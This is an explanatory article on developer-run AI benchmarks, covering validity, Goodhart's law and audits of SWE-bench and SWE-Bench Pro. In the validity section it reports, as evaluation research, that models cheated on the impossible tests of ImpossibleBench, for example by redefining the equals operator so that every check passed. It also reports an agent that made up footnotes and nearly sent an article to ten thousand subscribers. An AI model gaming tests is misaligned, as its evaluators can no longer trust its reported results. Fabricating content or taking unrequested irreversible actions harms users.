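# General AI benchmarks run by model developers, and what they miss about real-world capability

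## What general benchmarks are and who runs them

A general benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and people read the result as a measure of a broad ability of an AI model, such as reasoning, mathematics or coding. Most of these models are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and produce text, computer code or commands in reply to a request. Developers, the companies that train and release the models, publish benchmark scores with almost every new one. Because the tasks and scoring rule are fixed, anyone with access can repeat the test and compare results. People disagree about how much they can learn from a score about the work a model can do for someone, and about whether developers should test their own products.

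### From task to score

The work begins with collecting tasks. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, released Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning, in January 2025. Nearly 1,000 specialists from more than 500 institutions contributed questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes, according to the research group Epoch AI. The organisers tried each question on leading models and rejected any that the models could answer (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). Human experts then reviewed the rest. The final set has 2,500 questions, about two fifths of them in mathematics. One of the non-mathematics questions is how many paired tendons a small bone in the tail of hummingbirds supports.

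Tests of mathematics alone often have the same form. Developers have frequently used the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A problem from 2025 asks for the sum of all whole-number bases b above 9 for which 17 divides 97 when both are written in base b. In base b, 17 means b + 7 and 97 means 9b + 7, which equals 9(b + 7) − 56. So b + 7 must divide 56, which means b can only be 21 or 49, and the answer is 70. The grader checks only the final answer, so a model that guesses 70 gets full marks, while one that reasons well but makes a mistake in the last addition gets none.

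Coding tests use longer tasks. FrontierCode, from the AI coding company Cognition, has 150 tasks that maintainers of open-source projects wrote from real changes to those projects. One example in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is repairing faults in aiohttp, a library that programs use to communicate over the web. (A system card is the report a developer publishes about a new model.) The model being tested gets a copy of the project's code and a description of one problem, then works alone until it submits a patch, a set of changes to the code. The older SWE-bench, whose tasks auditors have since criticised, works in much the same way.

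A benchmark score depends on both the model and the harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, supplies tools and memory, and sets the number of attempts and the time limit. The basic harness for Humanity's Last Exam shows the model a question and tells it to give an explanation, a final answer and a percentage for its confidence. Developers also run the exam with tools. An online summary of Anthropic's tests of its Claude Mythos Preview model, titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists scores of 56.8% without tools and 64.7% when the model could search the web, open pages and run code.

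Next, an automated grader marks the answers. Phan and colleagues used another language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, and told it to pick the final answer out of the response, compare it with the reference answer and return yes or no, allowing a small margin of error on numerical problems. FrontierCode's grader runs hidden tests, which are short programs that check whether the patched code behaves as it should. It then applies a list of quality criteria, some of which a language model judges.

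The details of such a rule can change a score considerably. FrontierCode fails any patch that changes a file outside the task, even if the change is correct and helpful. Anthropic found that at higher effort settings, which let a model reason for longer, Fable 5.1 met more of the criteria for correct code but scored lower overall. Its score fell because it had begun to add small things nobody had requested, such as a comment in a neighbouring file. Some maintainers would welcome that comment, but others would reject the patch because of it.

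The last step is to calculate the score, which is the share of tasks passed, usually averaged over several runs because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. Anthropic ran each task 10 or 15 times per model and still reported a standard error of 1.6 to 2 percentage points, so a one-point lead on that test means very little.

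### Four roles behind one number

Writing a benchmark, running it, grading the answers and announcing the result are four roles. Readers tend to see only the announcement, so they can easily mistake the four roles for one.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) includes both tests and demonstrations. One demonstration is a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 30 hours. The product page, *Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic), lists results on 14 benchmarks. Anthropic chose which results to show and announced them itself. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls the launch graphics the company's "chosen charts". A rival's model leads on only one of the 14 benchmarks, a test of business workflows, and three have no rival's score.

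Outside organizations wrote many of the tests, including Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierCode. The announcement is less clear about who ran them. The product page marks a robotics simulation as run internally and refers readers to the system card for its methods. According to the system card for Fable 5.1, from two months earlier, Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself.

There were exceptions. The company Proximal wrote FrontierSWE v2, a set of 34 very long engineering tasks, and ran every model on it in its own harness. Anthropic only announced the results. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic ran the models itself in Claude Code, its own coding tool. Its results came close to those on the public leaderboard, which ranks models by score. Anthropic measured 52.3% for Claude Opus 5, compared with 51.8% on the leaderboard, and 42.0% for Claude Fable 5, compared with 44.5%.

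A developer can also use one of its own models as the grader. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on Humanity's Last Exam, it used an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, to grade the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 had reference answers to compare them with, so the grading required less judgment than grading an essay would.

Anthropic generally takes competitors' scores from their own publications or from public leaderboards, so two neighbouring numbers in one table can come from different testers using different harnesses. On one cybersecurity benchmark in the Fable 5.2 table, each developer's score comes from a different set of tasks.

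An independent evaluation is a test run by an organization that neither built the model nor sells it. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs these evaluations for most prominent models. Its page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives the model a score of 65 on the firm's own index of tests, the highest of 74 models. The page also lists a cost of $26.54 and a time of 44 minutes per task, which a percentage of correct answers would not show.

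Outside testers still depend on the developer for access and must follow its terms of use. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of Claude Fable 5, describes how the ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains a family of abstract reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified test on the model. The foundation would not hand over its private questions, because Anthropic's rules required the company to retain users' data. Artificial Analysis did test the model on Humanity's Last Exam, where it scored 53% and refused 9% of the questions. Anthropic reports 57.8% without tools, in a column that covers both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, so refusals may explain part of the gap.

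### Where scores stand in late 2026

Humanity's Last Exam was meant to stay difficult. In its early 2025 paper, the best model on the full set, OpenAI's o1, scored 8.0%. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a paper on another reasoning test, reported a top score of about 38% on the public leaderboard in February 2026. The later figures below are Anthropic's own.

| Date | Model | Without tools | With tools |
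|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | OpenAI o1 | 8.0% | – |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 74.2% |

The climb from 8.0% to 74.2% in under two years is real but overstates the progress somewhat. The later score includes web search and other tools, which the earlier one did not. The starting score was also low by design, because the organisers had removed questions that models of the day could answer. Scale AI also describes an audit that removed questions a model could easily look up and replaced some of them from a reserve pool. Comparing scores without tools is fairer, and those still rose from 8.0% to 60.9% by September 2026. Small differences are less reliable, since Fable 5.1's score with tools is 65.0% in the September system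 card but 65.6% on the November product page.

A score can rise for reasons other than a more able model. One is elicitation, the effort put into prompts, tools and settings to get a model's best performance, all of which a developer controls when it tests its own model. Another is contamination, which occurs when a model is trained on the questions or answers of a test it later takes. The model can then recall answers it could not have worked out. A model with web search may also find answers during the test, because people discuss well-known questions online. In its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss Humanity's Last Exam. It also had Claude Opus 4.6 check the records of each attempt for signs of a looked-up answer, and re-marked confirmed cases as wrong. A blocklist covers only the sites someone has thought to add, and it does not prevent contamination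 during training.

A benchmark becomes less useful when it saturates, meaning that top models score so near the ceiling that the test no longer separates them. Humanity's Last Exam was built in response to this problem. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of its paper published in *Nature*, notes that models already exceeded 90% on Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding, a popular older test. ARC-AGI-1, one of the ARC Prize Foundation's puzzle sets, is also saturated. In Anthropic's September table, four recent models from two developers score between 96.5% and 98.5% on it.

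Humanity's Last Exam has not reached that point, though it may be closer than a score of 74.2% suggests. Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of its reference answers, and if many of those answers are wrong, a perfect model would score well below 100%. In September 2026 its makers released a refined subset of 1,000 questions, on which Fable 5.2 has scored 80.2%. Newer coding tests leave more room for improvement, with the same model scoring 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0.

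### What critics dispute

Even an accurate score, obtained without cheating, may not mean what people take it to mean. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability its makers or users claim it measures, such as "reasoning". Predictive validity is how well a score predicts performance outside the test. Phan and colleagues wrote that a high score on their exam would show expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself show that a model could do research on its own.

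A test can also have one kind of validity without the other. An exam on obscure anatomy measures narrow knowledge, but its scores could still predict how useful a model is to an accountant if whatever makes models good at anatomy questions also makes them good at accounting. Finding out whether it does requires data from outside the exam.

Critics of developers' benchmarks claim that scores predict practical performance poorly, that competition for rank distorts scores, and that developers have a conflict of interest when they test models they sell. These claims often appear together, but each could be true even if the others were false.

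Benchmark scores could be a poor guide to practical work even if developers didn't compete with each other or test their own models. A university could write an exam, keep it secret, run it on every model and report the results accurately. A model might still do well on the exam and badly at a job if the exam has short questions with one right answer and the job involves making sense of a vague request over several days.

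Competition could distort scores even when independent groups run and grade the tests. If a high place on an independent leaderboard brings customers, developers have a reason to train their models for its tests. The scores could still be useful. If every developer gained five points this way, all the scores would be too high, but the order of the models would be unchanged. The order would be wrong only if some developers gained more than others, and even then the scores might track practical ability fairly well.

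Developers that benchmark their own models have a conflict of interest, because a company that sells a model gains when the model looks good, even if it has no competitors. They can still report accurately, and some of Anthropic's in-house figures are close to those reported by outsiders. It remains unclear how often, and by how much, the conflict changes which tests developers run, how they run them and which results they publish.

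## Theory: how a high score can go with poor performance at work

Suppose a model scores 80% on a test of office tasks, and a firm concludes that the model can do most of an office worker's job. Even if the score is accurate, that conclusion depends on further assumptions about the test and the job. Psychologists have studied such assumptions for decades, in a field called validity theory, because schools and employers draw similar conclusions from exams and aptitude tests.

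### From "scored 80%" to "can do the job"

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) applies validity theory to machine learning. It splits the reasoning from a score to a conclusion into smaller inferences and lists conditions under which each one holds. Following the test theorist Michael Kane, it compares these inferences to the spans of a bridge, because if one fails, the conclusion may fail too, however strong the others are. For a claim about how well a model would do a job, the inferences are that the tasks represent the work, that the grader marks what matters, that the test conditions match those of actual use, and that the result carries over to new cases.

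OpenAI put more effort than most test developers into making its GDPval benchmark represent real work. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each of 44 occupations, such as preparing a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, a newsletter's summary of research on tests for AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks), reports that GDPval covers 47.8% of human work activities. That was the widest coverage of any benchmark compared, and all of them together covered 56.5%. A high score can therefore leave much of a job untested. If a test covers half of a job, a model that scores 80% on the test but succeeds at only 20% of the other half can do 50% of the job.

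An automated grader can also accept code that no customer would want. Reiter's *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* describes ImpossibleBench, an experiment in which researchers gave models programming tasks with contradictory tests. In one case, a function had to return both 4 and 5 for the same input, so a model could pass only by cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5, a model from 2025, cheated in 76% of cases. Some models redefined the "equals" operator so that every comparison came out true. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary coding scores are false, because models have less reason to cheat on tests they can pass honestly.

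Even when nobody cheats, grading can pass poor answers and fail reasonable ones. ImageNet, a test of image recognition, gave full marks if the correct label was among a model's five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of a photo labelled "miniature schnauzer". A model that guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan is marked right. A model that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign is marked wrong, although all five guesses would be reasonable for a picture of a dog on a street.

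Test conditions often differ from those of an office. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews GDPval and two other tests of paid work. In all three, the model receives one set of instructions, works alone and hands in a result. It can't ask the client what they meant or show them a draft. GDPval also supplies only the files a task requires, whereas an office worker has to find them among many others. APEX-Agents, another of the three, adds duplicate files and half-finished projects to make the search more realistic, but it still leaves out a company's general policies and strategy.

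A mismatch in conditions can also make a model look worse than it is. The Remote Labor Index, the third test in the review, consists of projects, many in design or video, that freelancers had completed for clients. The freelancers had taken 29 hours on average, but the organisers at first gave models one hour per project and little of the relevant software. Brand and Burnham suspected that the early scores understated what the models could do, and the organisers later extended the time limit and installed more software.

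Finally, a result may not carry over to new cases, even very similar ones. Researchers rebuilt ImageNet's test set by collecting new pictures in the same way as the originals. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better more firmly than claims about how often a model will be right. A ranking may be enough for a firm choosing between two models, but a firm deciding whether to hand over a task at all also needs to know how often the better model fails.

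### What a test leaves out and what it lets in

Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that two main threats to construct validity are present in every test. The first, construct underrepresentation, means that the test leaves out important parts of the ability it is supposed to measure. The second, construct-irrelevant variance, means that scores go up or down for reasons unrelated to that ability.

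The American Invitational Mathematics Examination is an example of underrepresentation. Students take it without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. The number-base problem described earlier, for instance, ends with finding the divisors of 56. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) points out that success on such problems would not predict success with larger numbers, which language models find harder. A model that can run code can get around this weakness, but other omissions have no similar fix. For example, fewer than 10% of the 445 benchmarks reviewed in the paper used complete real-world tasks.

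Strict rules about answer format add irrelevant variance to scores, of the kind Messick called irrelevant difficulty. About a fifth of the benchmarks in the same review require structured output, such as JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. A model that solves the problem but misplaces a bracket can lose the mark, and its "reasoning" score then partly measures formatting.

Irrelevant easiness, by contrast, raises scores. Messick's example is a sight-reading test in which some musicians already know the piece. Contamination and looked-up answers also raise scores on AI tests. Reiter cites an experiment in which some models' scores on question-answering tests fell by 15% after researchers blocked a website hosting some of the test data.

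A flaw in construct validity can improve predictive validity, so whether a source of variance is irrelevant depends on what someone wants to know. Messick notes that difficult reading passages spoil a test as a measure of subject knowledge but may help it predict performance in a job that requires both knowledge and reading. Similarly, if a firm plans to feed a model's answers straight into other software, a misplaced bracket is a failure at work as well as on the benchmark.

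### Goodhart's law

A good test can become a worse measure because people try to score well on it. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern usually breaks down when people use it to control something, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) recounts. The usual wording of Goodhart's law came later: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reformulated Goodhart's remark in 1996 and Marilyn Strathern popularised it the following year.

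A two-part model shows how this works:

score = general skill + test-specific skill

A model's test score depends on general skill, which also helps at work, and test-specific skill, which helps only on the test. Test-specific skill includes memorised answers, familiarity with the question style and habits that please the grader. Suppose model A's developer does no training for the test, while model B's developer does a lot.

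| | General skill | Test-specific skill | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Model B | 55 | 12 | 67 |

Model B scores 7 points higher than model A, although A leads by 5 points in general skill, because B leads by 12 in test-specific skill. If both models had gained 12 points from test-specific skill, A would have stayed ahead, 72 to 67. Someone who sees only the published scores of 60 and 67 can't tell which model has more general skill, because many combinations of general and test-specific skill add up to those scores.

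Combining many tests makes a reversal more expensive. Suppose an index averages ten tests and model A leads model B by 5 points on each. If training for one test raises B's score on it by 12 points, B's average rises by only 1.2, so its developer would have to train for five tests to overtake A. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) describes the general problem, in which training for each test has a cost and a maximum gain, and a developer with a fixed budget looks for an affordable set of tests that would put its model on top.

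*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports an experiment that produced a reversal like this. Researchers selected training text that resembled a core set of common benchmarks. The resulting model scored highest on that set, with 66.5, but came third on other tasks, with 44.2. A model trained on an existing general dataset, DCLM-Baseline, scored 46.3 on those tasks. The difference was only about two points, and the other tasks were also benchmarks, so the experiment doesn't measure how much usefulness at work was lost. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) compares this kind of training to coaching for IQ tests, which improves performance on the tasks people practise but makes the results less predictive of how they do on others.

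A targeted measure can still be useful under Goodhart's law. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a version of the two-part model in which the second part is a random discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a bell curve, so that extreme values are very rare, the law has only a weak effect. If extreme discrepancies are common enough, a higher score among the highest scorers can go with a lower value of the thing people care about.

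Some of the gap between score and performance at work appears even if nobody trains for the test. When people pick the highest scorer from many models, they tend to pick one whose test-specific skill happens to be high, so its work will usually be somewhat worse than its score suggests. *Embedded Agency* calls this regressional Goodhart and compares it to choosing basketball players by height alone. It is one of four mechanisms that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished in 2018. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn against inferring the mechanism from the symptom. A high score and poor work don't by themselves prove that the developer trained the model for the test.

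### Why short tasks flatter a model

A model with no test-specific skill can still do worse at work than on a test, because most tests are short, self-contained tasks. Suppose a piece of work has n steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the chance of success is pⁿ. For 20 steps at 95% per step, this is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 99% per step, it is about 82%.

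A model that improves from 95% to 99% on a test of single steps more than doubles its chance of finishing a 20-step job. To finish 80% of such jobs, it needs nearly 98.9% per step. A model could therefore score close to the maximum on a single-step test before it became reliable at the longer job, and the last few points on the test would matter more than all the earlier ones.

The calculation is too pessimistic if the model can repair its mistakes, as people do. If it makes a mistake on 5% of steps but corrects four fifths of those mistakes, only 1% of steps stay wrong, and its chance of finishing 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. Mistakes also tend to cluster. A model that misunderstands the instructions may get most of one job wrong and then do the next without any errors. If 5% of jobs went wrong at every step and the rest at none, 95% of jobs would succeed with the same average accuracy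 per step.

Some evidence supports this reply. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) suggests that models will probably catch many of the slips they make during larger tasks, though perhaps not at the first attempt, but it does not measure this. Stronger evidence comes from MirrorCode, a test that Epoch AI developed with the evaluation group METR, in which a model must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The model can read the manual and run the original any number of times. In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, the researcher Tom Adamczewski reports that AI has rebuilt a program whose original has about 16,000 lines of code. He guesses, with little confidence, that an unassisted engineer would need several weeks. If a model got each step right 99% of the time and never repaired an error, it would complete a chain of 1,000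 steps about four times in 100,000, so it could hardly complete work of this size without correcting itself.

However, MirrorCode makes mistakes unusually easy to correct. The model can compare its output with the original's and see exactly where they differ. Someone writing a report for a client has no finished copy to check against, and may not discover a misunderstanding until the client complains. Some mistakes are also hard to undo. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a researcher had an agent copy a newsletter article to the newsletter's publishing site. The agent made up the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers. The researcher was able to step in. Self-contained tasks overstate a model's ability partly because they are short, but also because precise instructions help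 the model notice when something has gone wrong.

### Why tests have this form

Epoch AI attributes much of the gap between benchmark scores and economic effects to the purpose of benchmarks. Researchers build benchmarks to track progress, so they want tests they can run quickly and automatically on every new model. That favours tasks with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. *How close is AI to taking my job?* compares this to searching under a streetlight because the light is better there. Reasoning tests traditionally used text-only problems that an expert could solve within several hours and a grader could mark easily.

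Part of the explanation is that until the early 2020s most language models were too weak to do paid work, so researchers had little reason to design tests around it. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, recalls on the podcast that around 2019 it was unclear whether benchmarks correlated with anything.

Easy grading may also widen the gap between benchmark scores and performance at work. If developers can score a task automatically, they can train a model on it by rewarding correct answers. Epoch AI expects slower progress in writing than in coding partly because good writing is hard to measure. Benchmarks would then mostly contain the kinds of tasks on which models improve fastest.

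Burnham and Adamczewski disagree about how much of the fault lies with the tests. Adamczewski says that in 2020 he would have expected far larger economic effects from a model that could answer GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that are hard to look up. He suspects that the complexity of long, real projects is inherently hard to capture in a benchmark. Burnham thinks a high GPQA score is good evidence that a model can answer similar questions, but that nobody should have taken it as a forecast of automation. He also thinks firms need time to put a new ability to use, which would delay economic effects even if scores were an excellent guide to what work models can do.

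### How large the gap is

None of these arguments gives the size of the gap. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) calls it a "messiness tax" and suggests that it may work like a constant multiplier, c, on the length of tasks a model can do. If c is one quarter, a model that can handle eight-hour tasks on a test can handle two-hour tasks at work. If c stays at one quarter and the length on the test doubles every six months, the length at work doubles just as fast and stays one year behind.

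If the length at work instead doubled only once a year, then after two years the model could handle 128-hour tasks on the test but only eight-hour tasks at work, and c would have fallen from one quarter to one sixteenth. The essay's author is sure that the tax is significant but not convinced that it slows the rate of progress. Validity theory and Goodhart's law are compatible with a constant or a falling c, and with a c close to one or close to zero. Estimating c takes data on how well models do real work, and checking whether c is constant takes several years of such data.

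## Audits of the tests themselves

Even when a benchmark's tasks resemble real work, its scores can be wrong because the grader fails good answers or passes bad ones, or because the model saw the answers in training. The most detailed evidence of these faults comes from SWE-bench, a coding test from 2023 that became a standard part of model announcements. OpenAI, whose own models are scored on the test, screened its tasks in 2024, audited them in February 2026 and later audited the test's successor.

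### How a SWE-bench task works

SWE-bench takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each task starts with an issue, a user's report of a fault or a missing feature. A developer on the project later resolved the issue with a pull request, a proposed code change that included tests to check it.

As in FrontierCode, the model gets a description of the problem and the project's old code, but not the tests. The grader runs two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. The other set passed both before and after the human fix, so a failure there means the model has broken something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

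This method produces realistic tasks with little effort, but it uses the tests for a purpose their writers did not intend. A developer writes tests to check one change, often after discussing it with colleagues. SWE-bench uses those tests to judge any solution a model submits, even though the model took no part in the discussion.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that a function accepted a "copy" option but ignored it, and asked whether they were missing something. The project's developers decided to phase the option out, so the hidden test requires a warning with exact wording, including the version in which the option will disappear. A model would fail if it repaired the option or worded the warning differently.

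To remove such tasks, OpenAI worked with SWE-bench's creators and 93 software developers, who screened 1,699 tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague its description was and how likely its tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three rated it 2 or 3 on either scale or reported another major problem. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and the screening removed 68.3% overall. OpenAI kept 500 of the remaining tasks and called the set SWE-bench Verified.

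The original SWE-bench understated models' ability. GPT-4o, then a leading model, scored 16% on it and 33.2% on the new set. Part of the increase came from an easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose among tasks that reviewers considered equally difficult, as one would expect if many of the discarded tasks had been impossible.

### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026 the best reported score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were to blame for the failures that remained. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) puts the share with serious faults at 59.4%. The percentages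 correspond to these numbers of tasks:

| Fault | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require one particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check for things the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

A task called pylint-4551 has narrow tests. Pylint is a tool for checking Python code, and it includes pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of how code is organised. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable should hold. The user gave this example:

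```
class C(object):
    def __init__(self, a: str = None):
        self.a = a
```

The first line defines a class, or template for objects, called C. The second line lets whoever creates a C supply a value called `a`. The hint `str` marks that value as text, and `a` is set to `None` if no value is supplied. The third line stores the value in the object. Pyreverse ignored the hint and could not infer the type from `None`, so its diagram did not show the type. The user wanted the diagram to show "a : String".

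The developer who resolved the issue wrote a new function called `get_annotation`. The hidden tests include this line:

```
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The test file imports three functions by name from one of the project's files, including `get_annotation`. Nothing in the issue indicates that this name matters. If a model solves the problem with a function called `read_type_hint`, or without adding a function, the import fails and none of the tests in the file run. The grader then marks the solution as a failure without checking what it does.

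The wide tests in sympy-18199 come from a pull request that resolved three issues. Sympy is a library for symbolic mathematics, and one of its functions finds numbers x for which xⁿ and a given number a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If p divides a, then x = 0 is a solution, but the function missed it. The task description mentions only this fault, so models often repaired it correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

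The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full set of 500. If a model could pass none of them without outside knowledge, its highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the top score of 80.9%. Progress may therefore have appeared to slow because few solvable tasks were left, even if models were still improving.

The 59.4% rate applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, not to the other 362. OpenAI chose those 138 because o3 had trouble with them, and unfair tests are one reason a capable model fails. Tasks that o3 solved every time evidently have tests that a model can pass. Some of those tests may be too lenient, but the audit did not cover them. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page about its own runs of the benchmark, gives an earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of all the tasks were faulty. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, which is 16% of the full set, after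 checking little over a quarter of it. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Developers did not always run the same tasks. OpenAI used 477 of the 500 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, because some tasks did not run reliably on their computers. Epoch AI leaves out 16 for the same reason. It calculated that leaving them out would change the score of one model, GPT-5 Mini, from 59.9% to 59.8%, so such omissions probably matter far less than the faulty tests.

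Scores later rose well above 83.6%. Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 in June. A model that scores 95.5% fails about 22 tasks. Even if all 22 were among the 82 faulty tasks, the model passed about 60 of the faulty tasks, assuming the hidden tests had not changed.

Better guessing could explain part of this. OpenAI acknowledges that a model might think of creating `get_annotation`, and a more capable model may be better at predicting the names a project's developers would choose. It could also remember the name from training. Anthropic screens its results for memorised solutions, but memorisation is hard to detect on a task like pylint-4551, where a model only has to remember one name and can write the rest of the solution itself.

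### Fixes recalled from memory

The projects in SWE-bench and their fixes are public. When OpenAI released the Verified set in 2024, it warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of the tasks. The clearest sign of this came later, when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One concerned Django, a toolkit for building websites, and the task's tests required an option named `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly request. GPT-5.2 correctly wrote in its reasoning that Django had added an option with that name in about version 4.1.

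OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For each task, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description, the tests and the original fix. GPT-5 had 15 turns to get the model to reproduce them, and it could change its approach as it went. Another model judged how much each answer revealed. For the worst cases, a further check confirmed that GPT-5's questions had not given away too much. OpenAI found that all three models could reproduce original fixes or exact details of task descriptions for some tasks.

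The published examples differ in how much they prove. In one, GPT-5.2 received part of a description, which asked that Django make no database query when a username was missing. The model reproduced the two lines the original developer had added. A programmer who knew Django could have worked out most of the fix from this hint, but the fix also checked for a missing password, which the hint did not mention.

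Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word from astropy, an astronomy library. The original fix deleted those lines, so they were part of the old code, which a model receives anyway when it takes the test. The example shows that Claude had learned astropy's code in training, but it is weaker evidence that Claude had learned the fix.

Gemini 3 Flash had the least help, only the task's identification number. It still described the fault, that Django accepted usernames ending in a line break. It also gave the fix, which replaced `$` with `\Z` at the end of two patterns, and the line numbers of the change. The identification number contains none of this information, so Gemini must have seen the task or its fix in training.

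None of this shows how many points the models gained from having seen the tasks. OpenAI reports evidence that models were more likely to pass tasks they had seen, because they knew details missing from the descriptions. But it doesn't say how many of the 500 tasks each model could reproduce, and a model may remember a fix it could have written anyway.

Anthropic tried to measure the effect of memorisation on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. Without web access or time to reason, Claude Mythos Preview still answered 24.0% of the questions correctly. Some responses were long and contained real deduction, so Anthropic considers the 15.1% accuracy among short responses a better upper limit on memorisation. With its tools the model scored 86.9%, so memory could account for a noticeable part of that score but not most of it.

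### SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to use SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI. The newer test's public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The tasks tend to need larger changes, spread over several files. When OpenAI looked for memorised fixes in SWE-Bench Pro, it found far fewer cases than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

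The best score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of this test too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter examined each task's description, its tests and models' attempts at it, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks by reading the project's code and running the tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This process classified 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the set. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and by their judgments 249 were broken, or 34.1% of the set.

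Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The true share could be higher, because neither the agents nor the engineers examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. The agents and engineers also disagreed about what was wrong with some tasks, and their classifications overlapped in 74% of cases.

Many of the faults resemble those in the older test. The Decoder's news article *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the OpenLibrary project in which the instructions specified one space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail. Other task descriptions left out requirements that the tests enforced, or pointed models towards the wrong behaviour.

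Overly strict tests make models look worse than they are, but some tests were too lenient and had the opposite effect. They checked too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution could pass. For about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark), the engineers most often chose this as the problem. The agents' figure was about 30 tasks (4.1%).

Based on the engineers' figures, about 180 tasks have a main fault that would tend to make a correct solution fail. If no model could pass those tasks, the highest possible score would be about 75%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some of them, whether by guessing well, remembering the fix or finding it. Some passes on the 69 lenient tasks may also be for unfinished work. The audit counts faulty tasks but does not correct the scores, so it is unclear whether 80.3% is too high or too low.

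OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro without naming a successor, and called for experienced developers to write new tests specifically for evaluating models. It blamed much of the trouble on the source of the tasks, because the people who wrote the original issues and tests worked together and could ask each other when something was unclear.

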